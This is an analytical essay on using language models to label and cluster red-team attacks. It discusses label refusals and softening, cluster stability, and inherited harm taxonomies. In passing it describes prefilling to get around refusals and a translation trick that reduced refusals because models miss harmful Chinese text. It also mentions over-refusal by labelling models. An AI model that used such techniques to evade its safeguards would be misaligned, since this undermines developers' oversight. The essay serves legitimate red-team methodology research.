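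Tamkin and colleagues don't report results with and without these measures, so the effect of each is unknown. The measures probably did not remove the problem, since Clio was less accurate on harmful test conversations (84% against 94%) and gave flagged clusters overly generic titles. Chu and colleagues found that telling models to check for safety substantially reduced their harmful output. This indirectly supports the use of instructions, because it suggests that wording can make a model more cautious, and perhaps less cautious too.

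According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude 4.6 and later models return an error if a request ends with the start of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. Older models still accept it, and prompts for newer models can still include acknowledgements earlier in the conversation. Anthropic says developers used prefilling to get around unnecessary refusals, and that clear instructions should now be enough. It gives no figures for harmful material, so a red team that moves Clio's prompts to a newer model should measure refusals again. A team that runs an open model on its own computers can still use prefilling, because it controls all the text the model continues.

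Clio's prompts could also cause refusals unrelated to harm. The prompts for building the tree include an instruction to reason in a scratchpad before answering. Anthropic lists such scratchpads among the common causes of a newer type of refusal, which is meant to stop people from extracting a model's internal reasoning. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this type, and the remedy is to rewrite the prompt.

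### The opposite bias

Clio's prompts for proposing and merging higher categories include a slight preference for names that clearly describe harm, which could make labels overstate it. Suppose ten clusters contain requests for crime fiction, and in three of them the story is a cover for a drug recipe. The model could propose "Write crime fiction" or "Obtain drug recipes through fiction". The preference favours the second, and since every cluster needs a parent, the seven clusters of ordinary fiction could end up under a drug label. The final renaming might correct the title, because that prompt doesn't include the preference.

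Summaries also tend to emphasize harm, since those that omit part of a long conversation usually keep the more harmful requests. This helps red teams when attackers make small talk before asking about a nerve agent. But a conversation with one harmful request and four harmless ones then counts as harmful, so the clusters overstate how much of the activity was harmful.

The preference makes sense for Anthropic's original purpose, because staff investigate suspicious clusters before they act. A false alarm takes some of their time, but they may never review a harmful cluster that has a bland name. In a report that counts attacks by category, both errors matter equally.

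Softening and exaggeration do not necessarily cancel out. Refusals and softened labels probably affect the most extreme attacks, while exaggeration affects the ambiguous ones, so the record could make the worst attacks look milder and the doubtful ones worse. In the meme experiment, GPT-4o mini refused almost a third of the memes and also judged a harmless one hateful after connecting it, without any basis in the meme, to the displacement of Native Americans.

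### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to count refusals and report how often they occur. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models edit social media posts, some of them hateful, then removed the refusals from its analysis and published each model's refusal rate. It found refusals by having another model judge whether each output could be a social media post. A red team could similarly check whether each output could be the label of an attack. This would also catch outputs that answer the attack's request instead of labeling it, but not softened labels.

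Automatic counts of refusals need checking. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) detected refusals by searching for stock phrases and using a small model as a judge. A later check, which the researchers had validated against human annotators, suggested that 36.5% of the nearly 219,000 detected refusals were not refusals. The mistakes were concentrated in models that tended to write long, evasive answers. Refusals should be easier to detect in cluster labels because labels are short.

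Publishing the count also lets readers work out how far off the reported share could be. In the weapons example, 100 labels are missing, so the true share lies between 14%, if none of the refused attacks concerned weapons, and 24%, if all of them did. Reading a random half of the 100 refused attacks would take an hour or two and narrow the estimate to about one percentage point either side of 20%.

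Anthropic's prompting guide recommends giving the model a field that accepts only valid labels. This stops the model from filling the field with an apology or a reply to the attacker, or from inventing a label such as "chemistry question". But a model that would have refused may now choose the mildest label available, which hides the refusal. The list should therefore include "declined to label" as well as "no category fits". A fixed list can't prevent these problems in names and summaries, which are free text. The separate safety classifiers can also still block the whole answer.

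When one model refuses to label a cluster, a second model can label it instead. Anthropic says that sending a refused request to the same model again usually produces another refusal, and it offers automatic retries on a different Claude model. Such a retry may be enough for open refusals. A model from another developer is a better check on softened labels, because two models from one company are more likely to share habits of wording.

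The second model should label a random sample of all the attacks, including those the first labelled without refusing. If one model chooses "chemistry question" and the other "chemical weapons", a person can read the attack. If both models soften the label, comparing them won't reveal the problem. This could happen fairly often, since all nine models in the rewriting study refused some posts, and in the comparison by Atil and colleagues, models from different companies agreed with one another about harm more than they agreed with people.

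Using a second model only for refused attacks would also mean that the most harmful attacks get their labels from a different model than the rest, so a difference between categories could be due to the models instead of the attacks. The team should record which model produced each label. It should also avoid reducing refusals in ways that make the model less likely to notice harm. Im and colleagues cut GPT-4o mini's refusals on one dataset from 11.78% to 1.09% by translating the posts into Chinese, rewriting them there and translating them back. They suspect that models refuse less in Chinese because the models often fail to recognize harmful Chinese text. A labelling model with that weakness would refuse less often, but it would also soften more of its labels.

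## Whether the categories stay the same across seeds, prompts and models

A team that has counted refusals and compared the model's labels with people's has still examined only one run. If it ran the same pipeline on the same attacks again, some attacks would end up in different clusters and some clusters would get different names. Stability is how consistently the same attacks yield the same categories when someone repeats the analysis or changes it slightly.

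### Membership, names and counts

Membership is stable if the same attacks end up together. Names are stable if matching clusters get titles with the same meaning. Counts are stable if the number of categories and the number of attacks in each stay about the same.

Category names, membership and counts don't always stay stable together. Two runs might both group a fake bank call with a fake charity, but one might name the cluster "Write scam messages" and the other "Obtain passcodes and donations". Two runs might also each put 300 attacks under fraud but have only 200 of them in common. A chart of trends needs stable counts, a team that sends each category to a different expert needs stable membership, and a team that reuses the names as definitions needs stable names.

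A stable result can still be wrong, as when a pipeline files the letter to the aunt under fraud in every run. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, tested this with latent Dirichlet allocation, an older method that represents each topic as a set of word probabilities. They generated 50 artificial collections of texts from ten known topics and fitted the model 50 times to each collection. The fitted topics generally resembled one another more closely than they resembled the true ones.

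### What varies in a Clio-style pipeline

Some variation comes from chance, which differs between runs of the pipeline with the same settings, and some comes from choices that an analyst makes once and could reasonably have made differently.

| Source | Type | What it changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Random start of k-means | Chance | Membership |
| Sample of 50 answers for the naming model | Chance | Names |
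| Naming at temperature 1, which lets the wording vary | Chance | Names |
| Shuffled list of possible parents | Chance | Counts in the upper levels |
| Number of clusters, k | Choice | Membership and length of the list |
| Wording of the prompts | Choice | Summaries, membership and names |
| Embedding model | Choice | Membership |
| Labelling model | Choice | Summaries, and everything after them |

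Changes early in the pipeline carry through to the end. If a cluster's members change, it gets a different name, and the model may then place it under a different parent. Even when the members stay the same, random sampling can change much of the naming model's input. Two random samples of 50 attacks from a cluster of 100 share only 25 attacks on average.

The random choice of starting centres can change the groups k-means finds, as the twelve invented attacks show. Starting from attacks 2, 5, 7 and 9, it ends with attacks 1–3; 4, 5 and 8; 6, 7 and 12; and 9–11. With attack 11 in place of attack 9, it stops after one round with 1–3; 4, 5 and 12; 6 and 7; and 8–11. This solution is worse, with a total squared distance J of 0.24 instead of 0.20. The attacks that moved are the vaccine report and the one urging the assistant to admit that it hates its makers. A small change can move them because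 neither has a close neighbour. In a large set, the same would apply to rare harms.

The usual remedy is to start k-means many times and keep the solution with the smallest J. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), which clusters the output of conversations between models, used 30 random starts for every k from 2 to 10. It chose k partly by how well the starts agreed. It also excluded solutions with very small clusters. A red team that copied this rule could throw out solutions that isolate a rare harm.

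Tamkin and colleagues report no repeated runs of Clio, no random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and no measure of stability. They warn that several clusters may describe the same behaviour, and that Clio can't prove a pattern is absent, so elder abuse may be in the data even if one run doesn't list it. Anyone with their synthetic conversations could test stability by rerunning the pipeline ten times and measuring how much the 84% accuracy on harmful topics varies.

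Model outputs still vary between runs when the temperature is set to 0. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at temperature 0, and the small Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three models coded German survey responses twice with temperature 0 and a fixed seed, and only Mistral NeMo gave identical codes both times. For the other two, agreement between the rounds was above 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Choosing from a fixed list is evidently much steadier than writing free text, so cluster names should vary more than harm labels.

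### The adjusted Rand index

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well two groupings of the same items agree. It looks at every pair of items and asks whether each run put the two together:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs grouped together in both runs. E is the number expected by chance, a × b / N, where a and b are the numbers of pairs grouped together in each run and N is the total number of pairs. M is the average of a and b. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

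Suppose one run groups six attacks as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another as {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Six attacks form 15 pairs.

- Run one puts 6 pairs together, three in each group, so a = 6.
- Run two puts 3 pairs together, so b = 3.
- Only the pairs 1–2 and 5–6 are together in both, so S = 2.
- E = 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2, and M = (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5.

The index is (2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2), or about 0.24. Without the correction for chance, the two runs would seem to agree well, because they match on 10 of the 15 pairs.

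For the two k-means solutions above, the index is 0.56, although only two of the twelve attacks moved. In a large set, the index can instead stay high when a rare category is lost. Suppose two runs sort 1,000 attacks into the same ten groups of 100, except that one run splits five elder-abuse attacks off from the fraud group. The index is 0.995, even though the category a red team may care about most exists in only one run. A report should therefore also give the overlap for each category, which is the number of attacks that both versions contain divided by the number that either contains. For the group {4, 5, 8} in one k-means solution and {4, 5, 12} in the other, the overlap is 2/4.

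### Comparing names

The ARI ignores what the groups are called. If two runs produce identical groups, the index is 1 even if the model names the same group "Commit fraud" in one run and "Help relatives with wills" in the other. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about standard clustering measures in general. The paper describes a tool built at Google that does the same task as Clio without embeddings, by having a model propose topics from frequent keywords and sort the conversations into them.

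Counting identical names doesn't work either, because a model rarely words a title the same way twice. A team can embed the names and measure how similar they are, but "Write scam messages" and "Detect scam messages" would probably get a high score too. The scores also depend on the embedding model. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) scored the same cluster descriptions with two embedding models, and the one that Clio uses gave higher absolute scores, though the ranking of the methods stayed similar. A cut-off such as 0.8 therefore means little unless the team chose it by checking real pairs of names.

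A more direct test is to have people match attacks to names. Cohen and colleagues show a judge a few conversations from one cluster and ask which of several descriptions fits them. A red team could adapt this by showing a person attacks from a cluster in one run and asking them to choose among the names from the other run. If people mostly choose the matching cluster's name, the two names identify the same kind of attack, even if they are worded differently.

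### What repeated runs have found

Most researchers studying generated categories run the analysis only once. Where researchers have repeated it, agreement has varied widely. None of the tests below used red-team attacks as data.

*TriTopic* (2026) reports an ARI between runs of only about 0.72 for standard implementations of programs that cluster embeddings, though a low figure helps justify the rival method the paper proposes. Agreement may be lower still when a language model does the grouping itself. In *AgentGrad* (2026), a model clustered the same prompt-improvement feedback five times, and agreement between runs was 0.52 on one benchmark and 0.41 on another. The data differ too much for a direct comparison with *TriTopic*, but Nakashima and colleagues found the same tendency when they tested both kinds of method on the same data. Over five runs, taxonomies from CLIMB, which uses k-means,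 generally varied less in structure and size than those from TnT-LLM, in which a model writes the categories from batches of summaries. However, CLIMB's taxonomies had scored lower for quality.

An average can also hide whether a particular finding holds across runs. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) sorted records of failed reasoning into four clusters and found that one model's failures fell mostly into a single cluster. It then repeated k-means from 50 random starts and matched the clusters across runs. The same cluster dominated in 42 of the 50 runs, so a single run had about a one-in-six chance of giving a different answer.

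*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) clusters the answers that language models give to questions about brands. An earlier version reported 71 clusters and called three of them emergent because they resembled none of the original questions. All three lacked keywords. The researchers later removed empty answers and repeated the clustering with ten different seeds. The number of clusters ranged from 68 to 76, which looks fairly stable, but no emergent cluster appeared in any run. This is a warning for red teams, because emergent clusters are the kind they look for when searching for unknown harms.

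Thematic analysis, in which a researcher draws themes from interviews or other texts, has the same problem. *Prompt Engineering for Large Language Model-assisted Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2025) reviewed 12 studies that used language models for it and found that reproducibility was the main limitation those studies described. Some later results look better. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025), three models each analysed an interview six times, and each model's runs had an average kappa above 0.80. But the test used only one transcript, and Claude's highest and lowest kappas differed by 0.40, which suggests that an occasional run diverged sharply.

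Switching models changes the categories more than rerunning the same model does. Tamme and colleagues gave eight models the same sample of workplace interviews and had each write a codebook for each of six themes. The codebooks had between 15 and 25 codes on average. For workload, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote separate codes for working hours, causes of workload, recovery time, stress and overall sustainability. GPT-4.1 wrote three codes, none of them about stress. With red-team attacks, one model might similarly give elder abuse its own category where another has only fraud. But each model wrote each codebook only once, so part of the difference may be chance.

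They then had all eight models apply the codebooks that Opus had written. Krippendorff's alpha between three runs of the same model averaged 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model, while alpha between different models was about 0.69. Switching models caused more variation than rerunning one, so a team that finds high agreement by rerunning a single model hasn't measured the larger source of variation.

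### How model and prompt choices change conclusions

Unstable labels matter most when someone draws a conclusion from them. A red team might report that attackers sought weapons instructions more often from the new version of a model than from the old one. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the choice of labelling model and prompt makes such comparisons wrong. "Hacking" here means distorting statistical results, not breaking into computers.

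They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as detecting hate speech or the political leaning of a text, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. This gave 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one, or reversed its direction. The overall risk is

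(false differences + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

where the rate of false differences is a share of the cases without a real one, and the other two are shares of the cases with one. For GPT-4o this is (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2, or about 31%. The smallest models were wrong in about half of the cases, and conclusions drawn at random would be wrong in about 62%.

Those errors come from researchers who choose a reasonable set-up in good faith. Someone who tries several and keeps the most convenient can usually get the result they want. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. At least one combination hid a real difference in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, the rates were still about 70% for false differences and 68% for hidden ones.

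This is partly because a significance test has a yes-or-no result, so a few changed labels can flip a borderline one. Error rates were highest near the significance threshold, at up to about 70%, but were still substantial far from it. The models are also older than those a red team would use now. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which human annotators disagreed, so the models labeled the clearer cases. Every model also chose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a Clio-style pipeline generates the list too, which gives an analyst more ways to reach a wanted result.

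Baumann and colleagues found that prompt style, meaning the level of detail and whether the prompt contained examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation their analysis explained. But the analysis explained only 15% of the total variation, and they also report that small rewordings can change a model's output drastically. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found that changing a definition shifts labels without lowering the model's stated confidence.

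### Consensus across runs or models

A consensus method repeats the analysis, matches the categories across runs and keeps those that most runs share. It is well suited to random errors. It would have removed the three emergent brand clusters, as well as an odd title that the naming model wrote once at temperature 1.

But voting can't distinguish a rare category from an accidental one. Suppose elder abuse gets its own category in 30% of runs, because only some random starts group its few attacks together. In five runs, it has a 16% chance of appearing at least three times, so a majority vote would usually delete it. It has an 83% chance of appearing at least once, so keeping every category that any run proposes would usually preserve it.

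Another weakness of agreement between models is that they may have learned the same conventions. Much of their training text is similar, with many lists of harms that include "fraud" and "weapons" and far fewer that include "exploitation of dependent people". Switching to another developer's model may therefore help less than hoped. In the interview study, the four Anthropic models agreed with one another at about 0.71 and the four models from other companies at 0.68, although an Anthropic model had written the codebook.

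Models can also make the same error, which repeated runs would not reveal. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), human coders found 50 cases of people "expressing concerns" in software communities. With the basic prompt, Claude Haiku found 37, DeepSeek 35 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.

Consensus makes sense for counting common categories, where random noise is the main problem. For discovery, it makes sense to keep the full list of proposals so that people can read the attacks behind each category that only one or two runs produced. Some of these categories will turn out to be empty, like the brand clusters, and reading a few attacks is usually enough to find out.

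### A reporting protocol

Recommendations on the number of runs differ. *Introducing HALC* (2025) had models code 100 comments 50 times and found that five repetitions gave robust scores. The study of software communities treats ten as the minimum because its statistical test needs that many. For categories, ten runs are better than five because they give a tighter estimate of how often a category appears. A category that appears in five runs out of five could still have a true rate of appearance as low as about 55%, at the 95% confidence level. If it appears in ten out of ten, that lower bound rises to about 74%.

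A red team could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the attacks and write down the settings, the number of runs and the rule for matching categories before looking at any results.
2. Run the whole pipeline ten times with the same settings and different seeds, including fresh summaries. Within each run, start k-means many times and keep the smallest J.
3. Change one choice at a time and run each version three times: half and double the number of clusters, two rewordings of the prompts, another embedding model, and a labelling model from another developer.
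4. Repeat the analysis on random subsets of the attacks. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) did this with 100 random samples of 80% of its texts, which shows whether a category depends on a handful of items.
5. Match two categories if they share more than half of all the attacks that either contains. Each category can then have only one match in another run. The matching should use the level of the tree that the report will publish, since doubling k splits the base clusters even when nothing else changes.
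6. Publish the range of each count across runs, the ARI, and the result of a separate test of the names.

*Thematic Analysis of Unstructured Clinical Transcripts with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly recommends scoring reruns with the ARI and comparing the meaning of the themes separately. At the 2024 prices, and with the corrected estimates for naming and tree-building, one full run over the 2022 attack set would cost about $33. The ten repeats and the 18 runs with changed settings would together cost less than $1,000 if the other models cost about the same.

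A category could count as robust if it appears in at least nine of the ten repeats and in most runs of every changed version. A category that meets the threshold for repeats but disappears with another model or prompt depends on the original setting, and the report should name that setting. Less frequent categories belong in a list of candidates for people to read. These thresholds are conventions, and a team could defend stricter or looser ones if it chose them in advance. A robust category may still be wrong, so the team needs its unassisted control sample.

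If the share of attacks labeled as fraud ranges from 18% to 24% across ten runs on the same attacks, a rise from 20% to 23% between two months may only reflect variation between runs. To compare the months, the team should either cluster both months' attacks together or apply one fixed codebook to both, with the same model and prompt.

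## Whether a labelling model imports its developer's harm taxonomy

A category that appears in all ten repeats may come from the model that sorted the attacks rather than from the attacks themselves. AI companies train their models to follow company rules on harmful use. If a red team has such a model sort its attacks, the categories may repeat those rules, and the team may mistake them for findings about the attacks. The model would then put an attack that the rules don't cover, such as the letter to the aunt, under the closest rule.

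This worry rests on four premises:

1. Developers' harm taxonomies differ enough for people to tell them apart.
2. The labelling process contains one developer's taxonomy.
3. That taxonomy shapes the labels even when the red team supplies a different one or none at all.
4. The resulting categories match that developer's taxonomy better than they match anyone else's.

A reader can accept premises 2 and 3 and still reject premise 4. If most developers prohibit much the same things, a model may import a convention shared across the industry rather than one specific to its developer. Either could hide elder abuse, but switching to another company's model can help only if the taxonomy is specific to one developer.

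A taxonomy can enter the process by four routes, and only one of them runs through the model's training.

| Route | Example | Does another developer's model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Categories written into the prompt | The prompt lists the headings of a company's usage policy | No |
| Definitions learned in training | The model applies its own idea of fraud instead of the codebook's | Only if the other model learned a different definition |
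| Choices made by the pipeline's builders | Clio's prompts prefer names that clearly describe harm | No |
| Checks against the developer's own safety classifiers | Anthropic compares Claude's ratings with Anthropic's classifiers | No, because the standard of comparison stays the same |

### How much the lists differ

Company policies overlap heavily. A survey of red teaming, *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), compares the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. Both prohibit illegal activity and physical harm to oneself or others. OpenAI also tells users not to get around its safeguards, and Meta asks them to disclose the risks of systems that use its models.

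Taxonomies from other sources also overlap. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* compares its seven hazards with the categories of other taxonomies. One research taxonomy has a counterpart for each of the seven, although its "unlawful conduct" category matches several of them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged the categories of nine safety datasets, which used different names for similar violations. This produced 19 categories, which the researchers reduced to 15 by combining those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

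Developers' harm taxonomies differ in some less central categories. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) compares the prohibited uses of OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 2. OpenAI's list includes activities with a high risk of economic harm, such as gambling and multi-level marketing, but the Llama 2 list has no matching entry. Anthropic prohibits using Claude for political campaigning and lobbying. The default list of *SingGuard* (2026), a safety classifier, includes a category for politically sensitive content, which is not among the seven MLCommons hazards.

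*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some models censored information about figures from their provider's own country much more often than information about foreign figures. The study covers refusals and omissions in answers to questions, so it is only indirect evidence about how the models would label an attack.

Because companies' harm rules overlap, a list of categories is limited evidence that a model imported its developer's taxonomy. Attack 9, the request for a nerve agent, would break almost any company's rules, so a "weapons" category in a list that Claude wrote doesn't suggest that Claude took it from Anthropic. A separate category for campaign speeches would be better evidence, if other companies' models did not also create one.

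### Developer policies in benchmark taxonomies

The most visible way for a labelling model to import its developer's harm taxonomy is through a prompt that contains the developer's categories. A red team may include them unknowingly, because many ready-made harm taxonomies draw on company policies. In the simplest case, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* takes 11 categories directly from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit and provides 30 harmful instructions for each.

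Later benchmarks mix more sources. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that read both text and images on 272 harmful requests, divided into nine domains and 18 narrower scenarios. Its taxonomy draws on earlier benchmarks and the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The label definitions in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) draw on more than 20 documents, including Anthropic's usage policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its rules for handling severe risks), the EU's AI Act, several Chinese standards and four earlier taxonomies. The taxonomy in *HarmProfile* has similar sources.

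Some of the earlier taxonomies come partly from company policies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) derives its risk categories from government regulations and the policies of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek and Baidu. The benchmark AIR-Bench uses those categories and is one of the four taxonomies behind *Beyond Binary Labels*. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) organizes its prompts using 18 categories from AIR-Bench. A rule from one company's policy can therefore reach a red team through several intermediate sources, under a name that doesn't show its origin.

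Mixing sources reduces the influence of any one company's taxonomy but reinforces what the companies' taxonomies have in common, including their gaps. Neither the 18 scenarios in *MMJailBench* nor the 18 categories from AIR-Bench include the abuse of old or dependent people. Both lists cover advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law, probably because companies worry about being held responsible for their products' advice.

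According to *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), almost all such taxonomies are top-down, meaning their makers define the categories and then find or write prompts to match. The review describes an alternative in which red teamers create their own categories and researchers standardize them afterwards.

A developer that wants to know whether its model breaks its own policy should use its own categories. An inherited list becomes a problem when a team uses it to look for unknown harms, or reports the categories as if they had come from the attacks. Changing the labelling model won't fix this, but the list is in the prompt, where anyone can read and edit it.

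### Definitions learned in training

Definitions that a model learned in training are harder to inspect. Providers train models to follow the providers' own principles or specifications. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) points out that the published descriptions are often vague and that the organizations using the models have no control over them. The main question for a red team is whether a definition in the prompt overrides what the model has learned.

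Casanova and colleagues studied this question with toxicity and hate speech. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), their plain-language account, explains that people use these words differently. "You are awful at this" may be toxic in an online game, but it isn't hate speech because it attacks no protected group.

They tested nine models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba on six datasets of social media posts, game chat, news comments and forum posts, with 1,000 texts for each pair of model and dataset. Each dataset had its own definition of what counts as toxic, hateful or offensive. The first experiment had four steps:

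1. The researchers asked each model to explain the concept in its own words, for example what makes content toxic.
2. They embedded the explanation and the dataset's definition with six embedding models and averaged the six similarity scores.
3. They had the model label the texts with only the name of the concept in the prompt, and measured its accuracy against the dataset's labels.
4. They correlated similarity with accuracy across the 54 pairs, after removing the differences between datasets.

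The last step is necessary because some datasets are easier than others for every model. It in effect subtracts each dataset's average from both numbers, so that the correlation compares models on the same task. The partial correlation was +0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so models tended to do better where their own definition was closer to the task's. Similarity accounts for about a sixth of the variation that remains between models (0.41² ≈ 0.17).

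Memorization of the texts doesn't explain the result. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a text and measured how well it reproduced the rest. On three such measures, the correlation with accuracy was slightly negative, between −0.15 and −0.19.

The second experiment measured the rescue rate, which is the share of texts labelled wrongly from the concept's name alone that the model labels correctly once it also has a definition, examples or an automatically improved prompt. The rate was 34.8% overall and ranged from 27.8% to 44.2% between models. Fuller prompts corrected 51.8% of the mistakes made with a self-reported confidence of 60 to 70 out of 100, but only 20.8% of those above 90. Three rounds of additional instructions, ending with an explicit request to reconsider, corrected 18.7% of mistakes.

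Adding the right definition to the prompt also makes some correct labels wrong. Average accuracy rose from 80.3% without a definition to 82.0% with the right one, and 11.3% of the labels changed. Each text has only two possible labels, so every change either corrects an error or creates one. For 1,000 texts, these averages imply about 65 corrections and 48 new errors, a net gain of 17 correct labels.

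The third experiment supplied definitions from the wrong dataset, and its results are evidence against the idea that models ignore instructions. The table shows some of the conditions, averaged over models and the five main datasets.

| Definition supplied | Scope | Change in share of positive labels | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | Varies | Reference | 82.0% | 88.1 |
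| Hate speech on Twitter | Narrow | −12.1 points | 78.5% | 88.1 |
| Hate speech in news comments | Narrow | −7.2 points | 82.6% | 90.6 |
| General toxicity | Broad | +8.8 points | 81.1% | 85.0 |
| Toxicity in games | Broad | +13.1 points | 76.4% | 88.5 |

The models labelled far more texts as positive under broad definitions than under narrow ones. Their confidence hardly changed, so it could not be used to detect a definition that was wrong for the task. The definition also affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. On the news comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition, while the choice of model changed accuracy by about five points on average.

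The results of the three experiments are compatible because a definition can change how readily a model applies a label overall and still leave many individual errors in place. If a codebook limits fraud to cases with a false statement, the model will probably label fewer attacks as fraud, but it may still apply that label to the letter to the aunt.

Some of the persistent errors may come from mistaken human labels. One of the wrong definitions gave slightly higher accuracy than the right one, which suggests that the people who labelled the datasets didn't always follow the official definitions. When a human label is wrong, a model that confidently gives a different one should not change its answer. The researchers say their results measure fidelity to each dataset's labelling policy, not whether the labels are right.

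Casanova and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and comes mostly from yes-or-no questions about toxicity. All nine models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the study can't separate the effects of deliberate safety training from those of other training or of limits in the models' ability. Separating them would require matched versions of a model from before and after the later training.

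The study therefore supports a weak form of premise 3, that learned definitions can persist despite contrary instructions. It doesn't test premise 4, because it compared the models' definitions only with those of the datasets, not with any company's policy. The rescue rates show little sign of a developer effect, since Mistral's three models alone ranged from 31.6% to 44.2%, most of the range across all nine models. The plain-language account also suggests that a model's learned concept may lean towards the majority interpretation, which would make it a shared convention.

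### Models that apply a supplied policy

Some developers train models to follow whatever policy the user supplies. If this worked well, a red team could use its own codebook with such a model and worry less about the definitions the model learned in training.

Most safety classifiers use a list of violations that their developers fixed during training, as *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Even a model that accepts a policy may not use the policy's categories. In the tests for *AdaGuard* (2026), the classifier Qwen3Guard-Gen received the user's policy as context but still answered with its own fixed taxonomy. If it were used to label clusters, it would import its developer's categories.

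In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to judge text by rules written in ordinary language. They report that these models nearly match much larger reasoning models at finding violations of such rules. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) then tested whether a model's verdict depends on the rule that the text breaks. They took texts that broke a rule on the supplied list and deleted only that rule from the list. The texts then complied with every remaining rule, so a model that applied the list should have changed its verdict to "safe" every time.

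Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so for 64% of the texts, and for 82% when it reasoned before answering. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard model did so for only 36%, although Hoover and colleagues had trained it for this kind of task. Li and colleagues conclude that such models rely partly on their prior sense of what is bad and on the order of the rules. Shuffling the rules should not affect the answers, but it lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points.

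Overlap between the rules could also explain the result, as well as prior ideas of harm. A text that breaks the rule against fraud may also come close to breaking a rule against manipulation, and a model could reasonably flag it under the second rule once the first is removed. When Li and colleagues removed the whole list, the models called almost everything safe, so the models weren't applying a complete taxonomy of their own regardless of the prompt. Li and colleagues were also arguing for their own rival method.

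In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that judge text against a supplied policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a test in which a model received several policies at once and scored on a text only if it judged the text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model did so for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI developed it from. Because an error on any policy fails the text, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five policies and errors were independent. The gain shows that training can make a model better at applying a supplied policy, though OpenAI's best internal model reached only 52.2%.

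OpenAI's two other classification tests supplied the model with OpenAI's own policies or adaptations of them. An OpenAI model that does well on these may be following the prompt or applying what it learned in training. Its written reasoning can't show which, because OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain language from neither its own policies nor the supplied one. A policy that contradicts OpenAI's would be a harder and more relevant test.

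### Choices made by Clio's builders

The people who build a labelling system can shape its categories even if the model has learned nothing from its developer. Tamkin and colleagues wrote Clio's prompts, which slightly favour names that describe harm, and decided that every cluster must have a parent. Two of the naming prompt's examples, on sexual role-play and gambling spam, are close to activities that Anthropic has removed accounts for. Examples like these show the model what to look for, and a team that reused the prompts with another developer's model would give it the same examples.

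Builders also choose which conversations to analyse. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, and staff reviewed the resulting clusters. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. This violated Anthropic's usage policy, but the same cluster could count as ordinary office work under different rules.

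The case for Clio as a discovery tool is still strong. Its main question is what the user requested, and neither that question nor the clustering step uses a list of harms. Tamkin and colleagues present this bottom-up approach as a complement to tests that can only look for problems someone has already thought of. Clio produced clusters about dream interpretation, tabletop role-playing games and traffic flow, which are unlikely to come from a harm policy. It also found a group of accounts reselling access to Claude.

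Clio found a cluster about ageing populations and elderly care, which was unusually common in some languages other than English. The pipeline can therefore produce a category about old people when enough conversations concern them. If it misses elder abuse in a red-team set, that could be more because such attacks are few and scattered across other topics than because of Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic's usage policy matters more at the next stage, when staff use it to decide which groups of conversations are suspicious. A red team that borrows Clio's method can keep the open-ended grouping and judge the groups by a different standard.

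### Clio's concern score and Anthropic's classifiers

To look for errors in its safety classifiers, Anthropic had Claude rate 500,000 conversations on Clio's concern scale, which runs from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between each cluster's average rating and the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

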